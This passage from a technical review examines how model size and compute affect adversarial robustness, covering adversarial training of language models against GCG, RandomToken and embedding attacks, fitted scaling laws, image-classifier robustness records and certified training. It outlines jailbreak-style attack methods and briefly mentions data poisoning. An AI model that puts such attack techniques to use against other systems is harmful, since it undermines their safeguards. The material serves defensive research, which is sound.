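| Effect of size during adversarial training | Larger models respond much better | Larger models need fewer rounds, and the gap narrows | Larger models need fewer rounds but improve at similar rates |

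In the workshop paper, Howe and colleagues reported that larger models respond "substantially more effectively" to adversarial training, but that size makes undefended models little or no more robust. Together, these findings imply that larger models gain robustness faster during adversarial training. By the second version, the team had found that larger models were already modestly more robust before this training on most tasks, which could explain at least part of their better results afterward.

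The head start may have been hard to see at first because the test attack was long enough to beat nearly every undefended model. In the second version, Howe and colleagues chose the attack length separately for each task to avoid this, using 2 steps for WordLength, Helpful and Harmless, and 10 for the other three.

The first version also claimed that larger models converged to a higher level of robustness, in addition to getting there sooner. This was based on 30-round runs, in which the team looked for a plateau over the last ten rounds. Each round added 200 attacked examples to a training set that began with 2,000 clean ones, and the model then trained once on the whole set.

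A plateau in those runs is difficult to interpret. Once a 10-step attack has almost stopped working, it produces few examples that the model gets wrong, so progress slows even if the model could become more robust. The later, lengthening attack avoids this problem, but with it the largest model stops after five rounds, too early for its curve to flatten. The final experiments therefore don't show which size ends up more robust.

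In the second version, Howe and colleagues say that adversarial training reduces the gap between small and large models, and also that large models keep their advantage to the end. Both claims can be true, because the gap can shrink in percentage points while the ratio of attack success rates stays the same. For example, if training divides every model's attack success rate by ten, rates of 90% and 60% become 9% and 6%, and the gap falls from 30 points to 3.

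### Why larger models might need fewer examples

The head start has the most direct support of the explanations, since it was measured. But it doesn't explain why ordinary training leaves some large models harder to attack, and it doesn't fit the Spam results well.

The capacity argument from image classifiers doesn't seem to explain the results here. Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks failed altogether when trained against PGD, but the smallest Pythia classifier cut the success rate of the 12-step attack on Spam to below 10% within five rounds. It evidently had enough capacity to learn the defense at that level, although harder tasks or longer attacks might expose a limit.

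Another possibility is that large pretrained models learn almost anything from fewer examples. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger language models need less text to reach a given loss in ordinary pretraining. A larger model may already represent the difference between an email and junk text appended to it, so that adversarial training only has to teach it to ignore the junk. Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data, offers some indirect support. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* lists a result in which larger models were more susceptible to such attacks. If the same ability explains both results, it has little to do with robustness as such, and large models would learn bad behavior as quickly as they learn defenses. Howe and colleagues' experiments don't test this. One test would be to measure how many examples models of each size need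 to learn an unrelated task with no attacker.

Howe and colleagues also trained models on a different attack, RandomToken, which tries random strings of ten tokens until one works, without using gradients. This training reduced GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and helped large models less. The team suspects that small models detect attacks by simple rules, such as noticing an unexpected ending, and can learn these rules from crude examples. Large models may already know the simple rules and need more sophisticated attacks to improve further. The team didn't examine the models' internals to check this, and most of the models still failed more than half the time after the training, so the result is weak evidence for any mechanism. It does show that large models don't always gain more from an attacked example than small models do, and that the kind of attack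 matters.

A cleaner experiment would use the same attack lengths in the same rounds for every model size and start all the models from the same attack success rate. If the larger models still reached the target first, neither a head start nor a faster schedule could explain the result.

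## Robustness gained per unit of compute in language models

Larger language models need fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but each round takes more compute. Howe and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sample-efficient but less compute-efficient. In the same experiments, however, defending larger models took a smaller fraction of the compute used to pretrain them.

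### The same runs on three scales

Howe and colleagues find that larger models reach a given attack success rate in fewer rounds of adversarial training, but smaller models reach it with fewer FLOPs. Both patterns appear for Pythia on Spam and IMDB and for Qwen2.5 on Spam and Harmless. On Spam, larger Pythia models also need less adversarial training compute as a share of their pretraining compute.

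The order changes because each run of a larger model takes more compute. Defending a model ten times larger takes fewer FLOPs only if it needs less than a tenth as many runs, counting both attacks and training. Defending the larger model takes a smaller fraction of its pretraining compute if it needs fewer runs at all, provided that both models had the same pretraining data.

Howe and colleagues also compared models after adversarially training each one for the same small share of its pretraining compute. In both families, attackers found it harder to raise their success rate against the larger models. The comparison measured attackers' compute as a share of pretraining too, so it favors large models in how it counts both defense and attack.

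### Attack search and training

The FLOPs in these plots cover both the search for attacked examples and the training on them. The experiment's settings give a rough idea of how the total divides between the two. Each step of GCG tests 128 candidates, at one forward pass each, and computes a gradient, which *Risk Under Pressure* counts as three more, for a total of 131. Each round attacks 200 examples and then trains on 1,000, at three forward passes per training example.

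| Attack length | Forward passes for search | Forward passes for training | Search as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 steps | 235,800 | 3,000 | 98.7% |
| 64 steps | 1,676,800 | 3,000 | 99.8% |

This calculation assumes that all examples are equally long and that every candidate needs a full run of the model. The second assumption overstates the compute the search needs. The attack changes only the last few tokens, so a program can store its computations for the earlier text and reuse them. Howe and colleagues note that an attack at the start of the prompt takes much more compute because it interferes with this reuse. Even if reuse cut the compute for each candidate to a tenth, the search would still take about 90% of the compute in a round with nine-step attacks.

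Most of the compute needed for defense therefore goes to finding attacks, so savings there matter most. The method in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cuts the FLOPs per training step by 29.6% on average, partly by running the attack on a reduced copy of the model, with a moderate loss of robustness. Saving the same percentage at every model size would reduce the compute needed for defense without changing how it grows with model size.

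FLOPs are a convenient unit because they don't depend on the chip or the batch size. *Risk Under Pressure* argues that energy, computing time and money can be calculated from FLOPs with a conversion factor. The factor may differ between model sizes, though, since a model with a few million parameters can leave much of a large chip idle.

### A preregistered estimate

Howe and colleagues' plots show which models need more compute, but not how fast the requirement grows. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Jeremy Canale estimated the growth rate from their published data. He preregistered the analysis, fixing the method, the code and the rule for interpreting the results before looking at any outcomes.

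The main analysis covers eight Pythia models with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, each trained twice on Spam. The test is a 128-step GCG attack on 500 examples. The target, as before, is an attack success rate of at most 10% with clean accuracy nearly unchanged.

Howe and colleagues tested the models only every few rounds, so the exact compute at which a model reached the target is unknown. If attacks succeeded 14% of the time at one test and 8% at the next, the model crossed 10% somewhere in between. Canale's method, called interval-censored regression, uses both ends of this gap instead of guessing a point inside it. It assumes that the compute needed, $B$, follows a power law with random variation:

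$$\ln B = a + \alpha \ln N + \varepsilon$$

Here $\alpha$ is the scaling exponent, $a$ sets the overall level, and $\varepsilon$ follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a run crossed the target between compute levels $L$ and $U$, the model gives that outcome the probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln U - a - \alpha \ln N}{\sigma}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln L - a - \alpha \ln N}{\sigma}\right)$$

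where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The fit chooses the values of $a$, $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ that make the observed intervals most probable across all the runs. With so few runs, the usual formula gives error ranges that are too narrow. In simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true exponent only 90–92% of the time, so Canale used a wider version that contained it 93–96% of the time.

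All 16 runs reached the target. The adversarial training compute they needed grew with model size $N$ as $N^{0.60}$, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. The number of training examples fell as $N^{-0.42}$, with an interval of −0.52 to −0.31. The Pythia models all had the same pretraining data, so their pretraining compute grew roughly in proportion to $N$, and adversarial training compute as a fraction of pretraining compute fell as $N^{-0.40}$.

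| | 7.6 million parameters | 2.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute (FLOPs) | $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ | $4.7 \times 10^{21}$ |
| Share needed for defense | about 0.3% | about 0.03% |
| Compute needed for defense (FLOPs) | about $4 \times 10^{16}$ | about $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ |

The last row is the product of the first two. The largest model has about 340 times as many parameters as the smallest but a tenth of the share, so defending it takes about 34 times as much compute.

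### A model 100 times larger

The fitted exponents give these figures for two models that differ in size by a factor of 100:

| Measure | Calculation | Large model compared with small | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | $100^{-0.42}$ | about 7 times fewer | 4 to 11 times fewer |
| Compute for defense | $100^{0.60}$ | about 16 times more | 7 to 36 times more |
| Pretraining share | $100^{-0.40}$ | about one sixth | one fourteenth to just over a third |

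Each example takes about 100 times as much compute on the large model, but the large model requires only a seventh as many examples. Its total compute is therefore about 14 to 16 times higher, depending on which of the two fitted exponents one uses.

The comparison is between models of 20 million and 2 billion parameters. Applying the same figures to models of 1 billion and 100 billion parameters would require assuming that the power law holds far beyond the largest model tested.

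### Other tasks and targets

Canale repeated the analysis on three more tasks. He left out any model with less than 90% clean accuracy before adversarial training, which excluded the smallest model on IMDB and WordLength.

| Task | Model sizes | Exponent for compute | 95% interval | Interval adjusted for eight analyses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 8 | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 0.30 to 0.89 |
| IMDB | 7 | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 | −0.02 to 0.68 |
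| PasswordMatch | 8 | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 | 0.16 to 0.62 |
| WordLength | 7 | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 | 0.03 to 0.93 |

Running more analyses makes it more likely that at least one interval misses the true value, so the last column gives wider intervals for all of them. Canale's rule was to conclude that size helps, relative to pretraining compute, only if the whole widened interval was below 0.9. Spam barely passes, IMDB and PasswordMatch pass comfortably, and WordLength fails, although its best estimate is well below 1.

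All four estimates lie between 0 and 1, so on every task larger models need more total compute, but it is a smaller fraction of their pretraining compute. For IMDB, the widened interval extends just below zero, so the compute needed could be the same at every model size.

The estimate for Spam also holds up when details of the analysis change. It is 0.58 with a target of 5% and 0.47 with a target of 20%. Testing with 32 or 64 steps of GCG instead of 128 gives 0.50 in both cases. Leaving out one model size at a time gives values from 0.55 to 0.66. Excluding the embedding parameters, which make up most of the smallest model, gives 0.45.

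The type of training attack matters much more. Canale also analyzed the models that Howe and colleagues had trained on RandomToken, the attack that tries random strings. No amount of compute in the experiment got GCG's success rate down to 10% for these models, at any size or on any of the four tasks. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%, so there is no exponent to estimate. The exponent of 0.60 describes the models trained with GCG, and another training method could give a different value.

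### Possible errors in the exponent

Canale suspects that the training schedule raised the compute small models needed, because it lengthened attacks more slowly for them. They may have spent many early rounds on short attacks from which they learned little. If so, the true exponent is higher than 0.60, and large models have less of an advantage than estimated.

The four smallest models, with 7.6 million to 124 million parameters, all had the same schedule. The exponent among them is 0.25, which is lower than the overall estimate. If Canale's suspicion were correct, we would expect it to be higher. But the interval runs from −0.37 to 0.87, so this comparison can't show whether the suspicion is correct. These models differ in size only by a factor of 16, and each has just two runs.

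If the number of examples needed to reach the target falls as $N^{-0.42}$ and total compute grows as $N^{0.60}$, compute per example grows as $N^{1.02}$, almost exactly in proportion to model size. The average attack length on the way to the target must therefore have been similar for small and large models. Large models faced longer attacks in any given round, but small models trained for more rounds and so reached the longer attacks later. This makes it less likely that large models needed fewer examples simply because each one came from a longer search. It doesn't show how well the small models would have done with a faster schedule.

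A second concern is that the exponent may rise with model size. When Canale fitted a curve instead of a straight line on the logarithmic chart, it bent upward, but the evidence was weak ($p = 0.06$, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). Total defense compute would follow such a curve if parts of it grew at different rates. Suppose 95% of the smallest model's defense compute goes on easy attacks and grows as $N^{0.4}$, while the other 5% goes on hard attacks and grows as $N^{1.1}$. In this hypothetical case, the average exponent between the smallest and largest Pythia models in the analysis would be 0.63, close to Canale's estimate. At the largest size, however, hard attacks would account for three quarters of the compute, and the exponent would be 0.93. In still larger models it would pass 1, and the pretraining share would start to rise.

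Canale checked for a sharp bend by fitting the law without the 2.6-billion-parameter model and predicting how much compute that model would need. Both of the model's runs fell within the 95% prediction interval. This is only mild evidence against a sharp bend, because the interval is wide enough to reflect how much individual runs vary, typically differing from the fitted line by a factor of about 1.8.

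The calculation also leaves out the compute used for testing. By the same rough count as before, attacking 500 examples for 128 steps takes about 8.4 million forward passes, five times as many as the training round that uses the most compute. A developer has to run a test like this to know whether a model has reached the target. The compute for one test grows in proportion to $N$ no matter how quickly the model learns, so including it would move the exponent closer to 1.

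### Which budget to compare with

If a developer's budget grows as $N^{\beta}$ and the compute needed for defense grows as $N^{\alpha}$, the share of the budget needed for defense changes as $N^{\alpha-\beta}$. It falls with size whenever $\alpha$ is less than $\beta$. With Canale's estimate of 0.60 for Spam, the choice of budget has a large effect on what happens when a model becomes 100 times larger:

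| Budget | Growth of budget | Share needed for defense |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount for any model | $N^0$ | 16 times larger |
| Pretraining on the same data at every size | $N^1$ | one sixth |
| Pretraining on data that grows in proportion to $N$ | $N^2$ | about 1/630 |

The last row is an extrapolation from the experiments. Research on compute-optimal training, which aims for the lowest loss from a given amount of compute, recommends increasing parameters and training tokens at the same rate. Pretraining compute then grows as $N^2$, and the share needed for defense falls as $N^{-1.4}$. This assumes that the exponent for defense remains 0.60 when larger models also see more data. The Pythia models can't be used to test that assumption, because they were all trained on the same amount of data. Even if it is correct, the larger model still needs 16 times as much compute for defense, and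 defense's share is tiny only because pretraining compute has grown much more.

Model families don't always follow the compute-optimal rule. Howe and colleagues estimate that the smallest Qwen2.5 model had more pretraining data than the others. The 7-billion-parameter model is 14 times as large as the smallest but used only about eight times as much pretraining compute, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.8. With a defense exponent of 0.60, the share would still fall with size, but more slowly than in Pythia.

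Absolute compute is the more useful measure for a developer choosing how large a spam filter to build. In Howe and colleagues' experiments, the smallest Pythia model classified at least 98% of clean emails correctly, compared with 99% for the largest, so a larger filter adds little accuracy but takes more compute to defend. On IMDB the corresponding figures are 86% and about 96%, and a developer might accept the extra compute for the accuracy. The pretraining share is more relevant to a developer who is building a large general-purpose model anyway and has to decide how much compute to add for adversarial training.

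## Scaling laws for adversarially trained image classifiers

In the language-model experiments, researchers chose a level of robustness and measured how much compute each model size needed to reach it. Researchers studying image classifiers have mostly fixed the amount of compute instead, then estimated how robust a classifier can become and how large it should be. Two teams fitted such scaling laws, both on CIFAR-10 with the usual l-infinity limit of 8/255. One concluded that extra compute improves robustness very little, while the other used its law to train a network that set a record.

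### A first estimate from 320 networks

In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 WideResNets, the architecture that most robustness research on CIFAR-10 uses, with 36 to 266 million parameters. They also varied the loss, activation function, training length and number of attack steps (1 to 10). Some runs added a million synthetic images to the training data.

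The team then sorted the runs into 19 bins by compute, took the best accuracy under AutoAttack in each bin, and fitted a power law to these best results:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \propto \text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}$$

Ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by $10^{0.01}$, or about 1.023, so a classifier at 60% would rise to 61.4%.

The best of the 320 runs reached 60.14%, when the record was 71%. By the fitted law, closing that gap would take about 18 million times as much compute, though this estimate is unreliable because the exponent is so small and heavily rounded. The record-holding network was about the same size as the largest in the experiment and certainly did not use millions of times more compute, but it trained on 50 million synthetic images instead of one million.

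Part of the shortfall came from the training recipe. Debenedetti and colleagues copied a setup whose developers had reported 63.58%, but they got 59.92% and could not explain the difference. They ran each configuration only once, so they could not give error ranges.

To see which choices mattered most, they fitted a model that predicts a run's accuracy from its settings. Synthetic data, the loss and the number of parameters were the most useful predictors. In runs without synthetic images, accuracy depended heavily on the loss and on whether the final network's weights were averaged over the course of training. With synthetic images, the loss and weight averaging mattered less and model size mattered more.

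### Synthetic training images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and Schmidt and colleagues' analysis suggests that robust learning can need far more. Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, can supply them. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, gives an idea of the effect. These are the results for one network design with 267 million parameters:

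| Year | Synthetic images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 57.1% |
| Early 2021 | 1 million | 64.2% |
| Late 2021 | 100 million | 66.1% |
| 2023 | 50 million | 70.7% |

Robust accuracy rose by more than 13 points with no increase in model size. Other parts of the training also changed between these entries, so the synthetic images don't explain the whole gain. Image quality also seems to matter, since the 2023 network used half as many synthetic images as its predecessor, but from a better diffusion model.

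Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. They trained a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates them to one another, and varied only the mixture of real and synthetic training images. Its accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack was 56.9% with only real images, 73.8% with 90% synthetic images, and 73.6% with only synthetic images.

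### A law with separate terms for size and data

Bartoldson and colleagues included image quantity and quality in their scaling law. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. With rare exceptions, they trained each network on each image only once, so a larger $D$ meant more new images rather than repeated ones.

The images came from seven generator settings of different quality. Their Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, ranged from 1.65 for the best set to 35.54 for the worst. An FID of 0 would mean that these statistics were identical.

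For images of perfect quality, the fitted law is

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $L$ is the test loss, which combines errors on clean images with a penalty for answers that change under attack. The first term shrinks as the network grows, the second shrinks as the number of training images grows, and $E$ is a floor that neither can lower. The constants are in the appendix:

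| Constant | Fitted value |
|---|---|
| $\alpha$ (network size) | 0.24 |
| $\beta$ (training images) | 0.23 |
| $A$ | 6.69 |
| $B$ | 9.89 |
| $E$ | 0.48 |

Doubling the network multiplies the first term by about 0.85, and doubling the number of images does the same to the second.

For imperfect images with an FID of $q$, the law multiplies $E$ by $(1+q)^{0.16}$ and $B$ by $(1+q)^{-0.28}$. Worse images therefore raise the floor and reduce the gain from adding more of them. With the best generator, the floor is about 0.56 instead of 0.48.

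The law does not fit every run. Bartoldson and colleagues left out networks with fewer than 100 million parameters trained on more than 10 million good images, because these networks did worse than the law predicts. Including them barely changes the constants, but the misfit is expected from the capacity argument, since a small network eventually stops benefiting from more data.

### The best network size for a given budget

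A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger network and more training images. For these WideResNets, the compute for training is

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 7822\,ND$$

The factor is so large partly because each image takes the equivalent of 27 forward passes. A WideResNet also applies each filter at many positions in the image, so it uses each parameter about 145 times per pass. At 2 FLOPs per use, the factor is 27 × 145 × 2, or roughly 7,800.

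To find the best size, write $c$ for the budget divided by 7822, so that $D = c/N$. Substituting this into the law leaves a function of $N$ alone, and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At the best size, then, a small percentage increase in $N$ lowers the loss by exactly as much as the same percentage increase in $D$. Solving for $N$ and $D$ gives

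$$N^* \propto c^{\,\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D^* \propto c^{\,\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

Because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are almost equal, both exponents are close to one half. Bartoldson and colleagues report 0.48 for network size and 0.52 for images. With ten times the compute, the best allocation is therefore a network about 3.0 times larger and 3.3 times as many images.

This even split depends on having good images. In separate fits to each set of images, the exponents were 0.56 and 0.43 for one of the best sets but 0.73 and 0.27 for the worst, so more of the budget should go to the network when additional images are poor.

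Under the same formulas, returns diminish quickly. Halving the part of the loss above the floor takes a network about 18 times larger and about 20 times as many images, and so about 370 times the compute.

The law also implied that the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its budget. A network with 79 million parameters can process more than three times as many images with the same compute. Using the constants for the best generator, the loss breaks down like this:

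| | 267 million parameters | 79 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Images processed | 100 million | about 340 million |
| Size term | 0.064 | 0.085 |
| Data term | 0.109 | 0.082 |
| Floor | 0.561 | 0.561 |
| Predicted loss | 0.733 | 0.728 |

The smaller network loses a little on the first term but gains slightly more on the second. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it to 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger one. It also needs less than a third as much compute to run.

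Near the best network size, the compute needed to reach a given loss changes little. A network half that size needs about 2.2 times as many images to reach the same loss, so training it takes only about 10% more compute. Each later use of the network takes half as much compute, so a developer who expects heavy use would probably accept the extra training.

The team got its best result by scaling both. Its network with 366 million parameters, trained on 500 million images, correctly classified 73.71% of test images under AutoAttack. Clean accuracy was 93.68%, so attacks succeeded on about 21% of the images the network had classified correctly, compared with 24% for the previous record holder. Unlike Mądry and colleagues' wider network, it therefore improved more than clean accuracy.

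### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues converted loss to accuracy with a straight line fitted to their runs:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

At the floor of 0.48, this gives 89.8%, the predicted limit for an infinitely large network trained on an unlimited number of perfect images. With images from the best generator in the study, the floor is higher and the limit is about 84%.

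The team estimates that getting close to 90% would take $10^{30}$ FLOPs, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 GPUs. That is several hundred million times the compute used by the record network. For this task of sorting small images into ten classes, their formula implies a network with trillions of parameters, trained on tens of trillions of images.

Better images would help more than most realistic increases in compute. At $10^{25}$ FLOPs, several thousand times the compute of the record run, the law predicts a loss of 0.61 (about 80% accuracy) with images from one of the best generators and 0.53 (about 86%) with perfect images.

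The ceiling is below 100% because attacks within the 8/255 limit, which are supposed to leave the right answer unchanged, sometimes change it on small images. To find out how often this happens, the researchers took the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack and showed the altered versions to three people and to GPT-4.

The people classified about 64% of them correctly on average. If we assume that people would also get the 7,371 images that the network got right, their overall accuracy is 90.46%. On the same assumption, GPT-4 would score 85.31%.

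The researchers counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four raters classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 altered images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had made the object look like a different one, such as a horse like a dog, and most raters made the same mistake as the network. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

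The predicted limit of 89.8% is close to the human score of 90.46%, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks and could be due to chance. All three people tested belonged to the research team. AutoAttack also generated the images to fool the network rather than people, and an attack aimed at people might have lowered their score.

The estimated ceiling also depends on the formula. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a power law with no floor to the lowest loss at each level of compute. For $10^{25}$ FLOPs and images with an FID of 1.76, it predicts a loss of 0.50. The formula with a floor gives a minimum loss of 0.56 on those images, however much compute is used. The largest run used a little over $10^{21}$ FLOPs, too few to tell which formula is right. The invalid images make some ceiling below 100% very plausible, but its exact height is an extrapolation.

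### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Under both laws, robustness grows slowly with compute, but the rates differ. Under Debenedetti and colleagues' law, a model at 60% accuracy gains 1.4 points from ten times the compute. Under Bartoldson and colleagues' law, a model at 71% gains about 3 points from the same increase, even though further gains ought to be harder at that level.

The main reason is probably that Debenedetti and colleagues used the extra compute for larger networks, longer attacks or more passes over the same images. None of these supplies new images, so the data term in the loss stayed high. They had at most a million synthetic images, whereas even their smallest network would be paired with roughly 100 million under the law of Bartoldson and colleagues.

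The formula shows what happens if a developer scales only one ingredient. Suppose that a network starts at the best size for its budget. The table gives the share of the removable loss that is left after spending more compute in three different ways:

| Compute | Larger network only | More images only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times more | 67% | 67% | 58% |
| 10,000 times more | 56% | 55% | 34% |

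Enlarging only the network can never remove more than about half of the removable loss, because the other half comes from the shortage of images. Over the first hundredfold increase, enlarging only the network or only the image collection does modestly worse than enlarging both, but beyond that it does much worse. A developer with a fixed collection of images should therefore expect diminishing gains from bigger networks, even if those networks would help a developer with more images.

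This also qualifies the finding from language models that smaller models reach a target with less compute. Among image classifiers, a small network needs the least compute to reach a modest level of robustness, but a higher level needs a larger network and more data.

### The record since 2024

In April 2026, the 73.71% network was still first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list for l-infinity attacks, and the 79-million-parameter network was third. The second-placed entry, which adds an operation to the first-placed network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack cut that to 73.10%.

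Wu, Song and colleagues trained a large vision transformer to 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack, a higher result that does not appear on the leaderboard. Their experiments also allow a rough comparison between using a larger network and training for longer. In this comparison, one training pass is 50,000 images, and the relative compute comes from the training speeds they report.

| Network | Training passes | Relative compute | Robust accuracy |
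|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller transformer | 2,000 | 1 | 71.31% |
| Larger transformer | 2,000 | 3.3 | 72.17% |
| Smaller transformer | 6,000 | 3 | 72.52% |
| Larger transformer | 10,000 | 16 | 74.97% |

For about the same compute, longer training helped slightly more than a larger network. Doing both added 3.7 points, more than the sum of the two separate gains (2.1 points). But the last run was also much longer than the third, so this doesn't show that size and training length reinforce each other.

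These runs used only 50 million synthetic images. In the longest run, the network must have trained on each one about eight times, and it still improved. The law of Bartoldson and colleagues covers images used once, so it does not predict how much repetition helps.

So far the law has held up reasonably well. The record network was larger than any network used in the fit and used five times as many images, yet the rounded constants give an accuracy of about 74%, close to the measured figure. The transformer did about a point better than the record network after processing the same number of images. This doesn't refute the law, because the law describes WideResNets and a different design can have different constants. Results around 75% are still too far below the ceiling to test it.

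### Certified training

*Certified* classifiers, a different kind of robust classifier, offer an independent check on the roles of size and data. A certified classifier comes with a proof that no input change within a given limit can alter its answer, whereas AutoAttack can only show that four particular attacks failed.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how one family of these classifiers works. Its design keeps the network's Lipschitz constant $\mathcal{L}$ at a known value, usually 1. If the gap between the highest class score and the second highest is $M$, no change with an l2 size below

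$$\frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,\mathcal{L}}$$

can change the answer. With $\mathcal{L} = 1$ and a gap of 0.2, the guaranteed distance is about 0.14, or 36/255, a common test setting. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a guarantee at the chosen distance.

These guarantees greatly reduce accuracy. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists certified results on CIFAR-10 that reach only about 35% for the l-infinity limit of 8/255. Most work on certified networks uses l2 limits that are easier to meet, so its trends can be compared with the AutoAttack record but its percentages can't.

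Prach and Lampert trained certified networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and kept compute constant by making more passes over the smaller subsets. Each doubling of the number of images added about five points of certified accuracy at 36/255. Longer training on the same images helped much less, and its benefit levelled off. Adding up to a million synthetic images raised accuracy further, but the gains eventually faded when network size was fixed.

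They also investigated why robust classifiers need so many images. They split the images into components and removed the 512 that vary most across the dataset, leaving only 2% of the total variation. An ordinary network trained on what remained still classified 85% of test images correctly, but a certified network classified only 9% correctly, no better than guessing. As in their lookup-table problem, an ordinary classifier can use faint signals that are useless to a robust one.

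Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, provide the clearest evidence on size, because they scaled certified networks with and without synthetic images. These are their results on CIFAR-10 at three l2 distances:

| Parameters | Synthetic images | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | No | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| 256 million | No | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| 256 million | Yes | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
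| 512 million | Yes | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without synthetic images, quadrupling the network's size raised certified accuracy at the smallest distance but lowered it at the two larger ones. Hu and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting on a small dataset. With synthetic images, the larger network did better at all three distances. Adding the images to the 256-million-parameter network helped far more than doubling the network's size afterward.

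On ImageNet, which has many more real images, larger networks had higher certified accuracy even without synthetic data. Hu and colleagues used 400 of its classes and widened a 32-layer network in four steps, doubling the parameters each time, from about 64 million to 1 billion. Certified accuracy at an l2 distance of 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%, gaining 1.6 to 2.0 points per step with no sign of levelling off. Adding layers helped less reliably, since going from 8 to 32 added 3.8 points but going from 64 to 128 added nothing.

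## Cheaper ways to produce training attacks for large models

Most of the compute for defending a language model goes to finding attacks, because a text attack like GCG must run the model on every token replacement it tries. Researchers have tried to reduce this compute by attacking the model's internal representations, training on short or weak attacks, reusing attacks found on another model, and training a second model to write attacks.

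### How a saving affects growth with size

The compute needed to defend a model with $N$ parameters is roughly proportional to

$$n(N)\,\big[s(N)+3\big]\,N$$

Here $n$ is the number of attacked examples the model needs, $s$ is the number of forward passes needed to find each one, and 3 is the number needed to train on it. The last factor accounts for the extra compute each pass takes in a larger model. In the Pythia experiments on Spam, $n$ fell with model size while $s$ stayed about the same, giving an overall exponent of 0.60.

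Cutting $s$ from 1,000 to 10 at every model size reduces the compute about 77-fold but barely affects the exponent if $n$ stays the same. The exponent changes only if the reduction depends on model size. That would happen if large models learned less than small ones from attacks that take little compute to produce, as they seemed to when Howe and colleagues trained them on random strings.

Finding a successful attack may also get harder as models grow, but only for some attack methods. *Risk Under Pressure* compared Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The largest resisted GCG much better than the smallest, but JailBroken, an attack that needs little compute, worked nearly as well on the largest as on the smallest.

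### Attacks on embeddings

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and from then on works only with numbers. Unlike tokens, these numbers can change by small amounts, so PGD works on them much as it does on pixels.

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) start from a harmful request and a harmful answer to it. They use ten gradient steps to shift the embedding of every token in the request, within a small limit, to make that answer more likely. They then train the model to refuse despite the shift. The shifted embeddings don't correspond to any text, so no user could type such an attack.

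The table compares CAPO, one version of this method, with R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG attacks. The averages in the third row can be calculated from the other figures.

| | R2D2 (text) | CAPO (embeddings) |
|---|---|---|
| Passes to compute one attack | 2,570 | 20 |
| Attacked prompts in training, counting repeats | 512,000 | 23,040 |
| Average passes per prompt | 324 | 24 |
| Total passes | 165.6 million | 0.55 million |

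Xhonneux and colleagues report that CAPO used 299 times fewer passes in total than R2D2. Much of that reduction has little to do with embeddings, because CAPO trained on 22 times fewer prompts. It also used about 13 times fewer passes per prompt. This per-prompt reduction is well below the 128-fold reduction for a single attack because R2D2 stores its attacks and updates them only occasionally.

Training on embedding attacks takes less compute and still protected against text attacks. PAIR, an attack in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt to fool another, succeeded 40% of the time against a model trained with R2D2 and 10% of the time against a similar model trained on embedding attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. All the models used to calculate that correlation were versions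 of one 2-billion-parameter model, and the reported p-value fits a sample of only four.

The full study covers five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They come from different families and had different limits on the attack, so the results can't isolate the effect of size. The team didn't have enough compute to try models with 70 billion parameters.

### Attacks on internal activations

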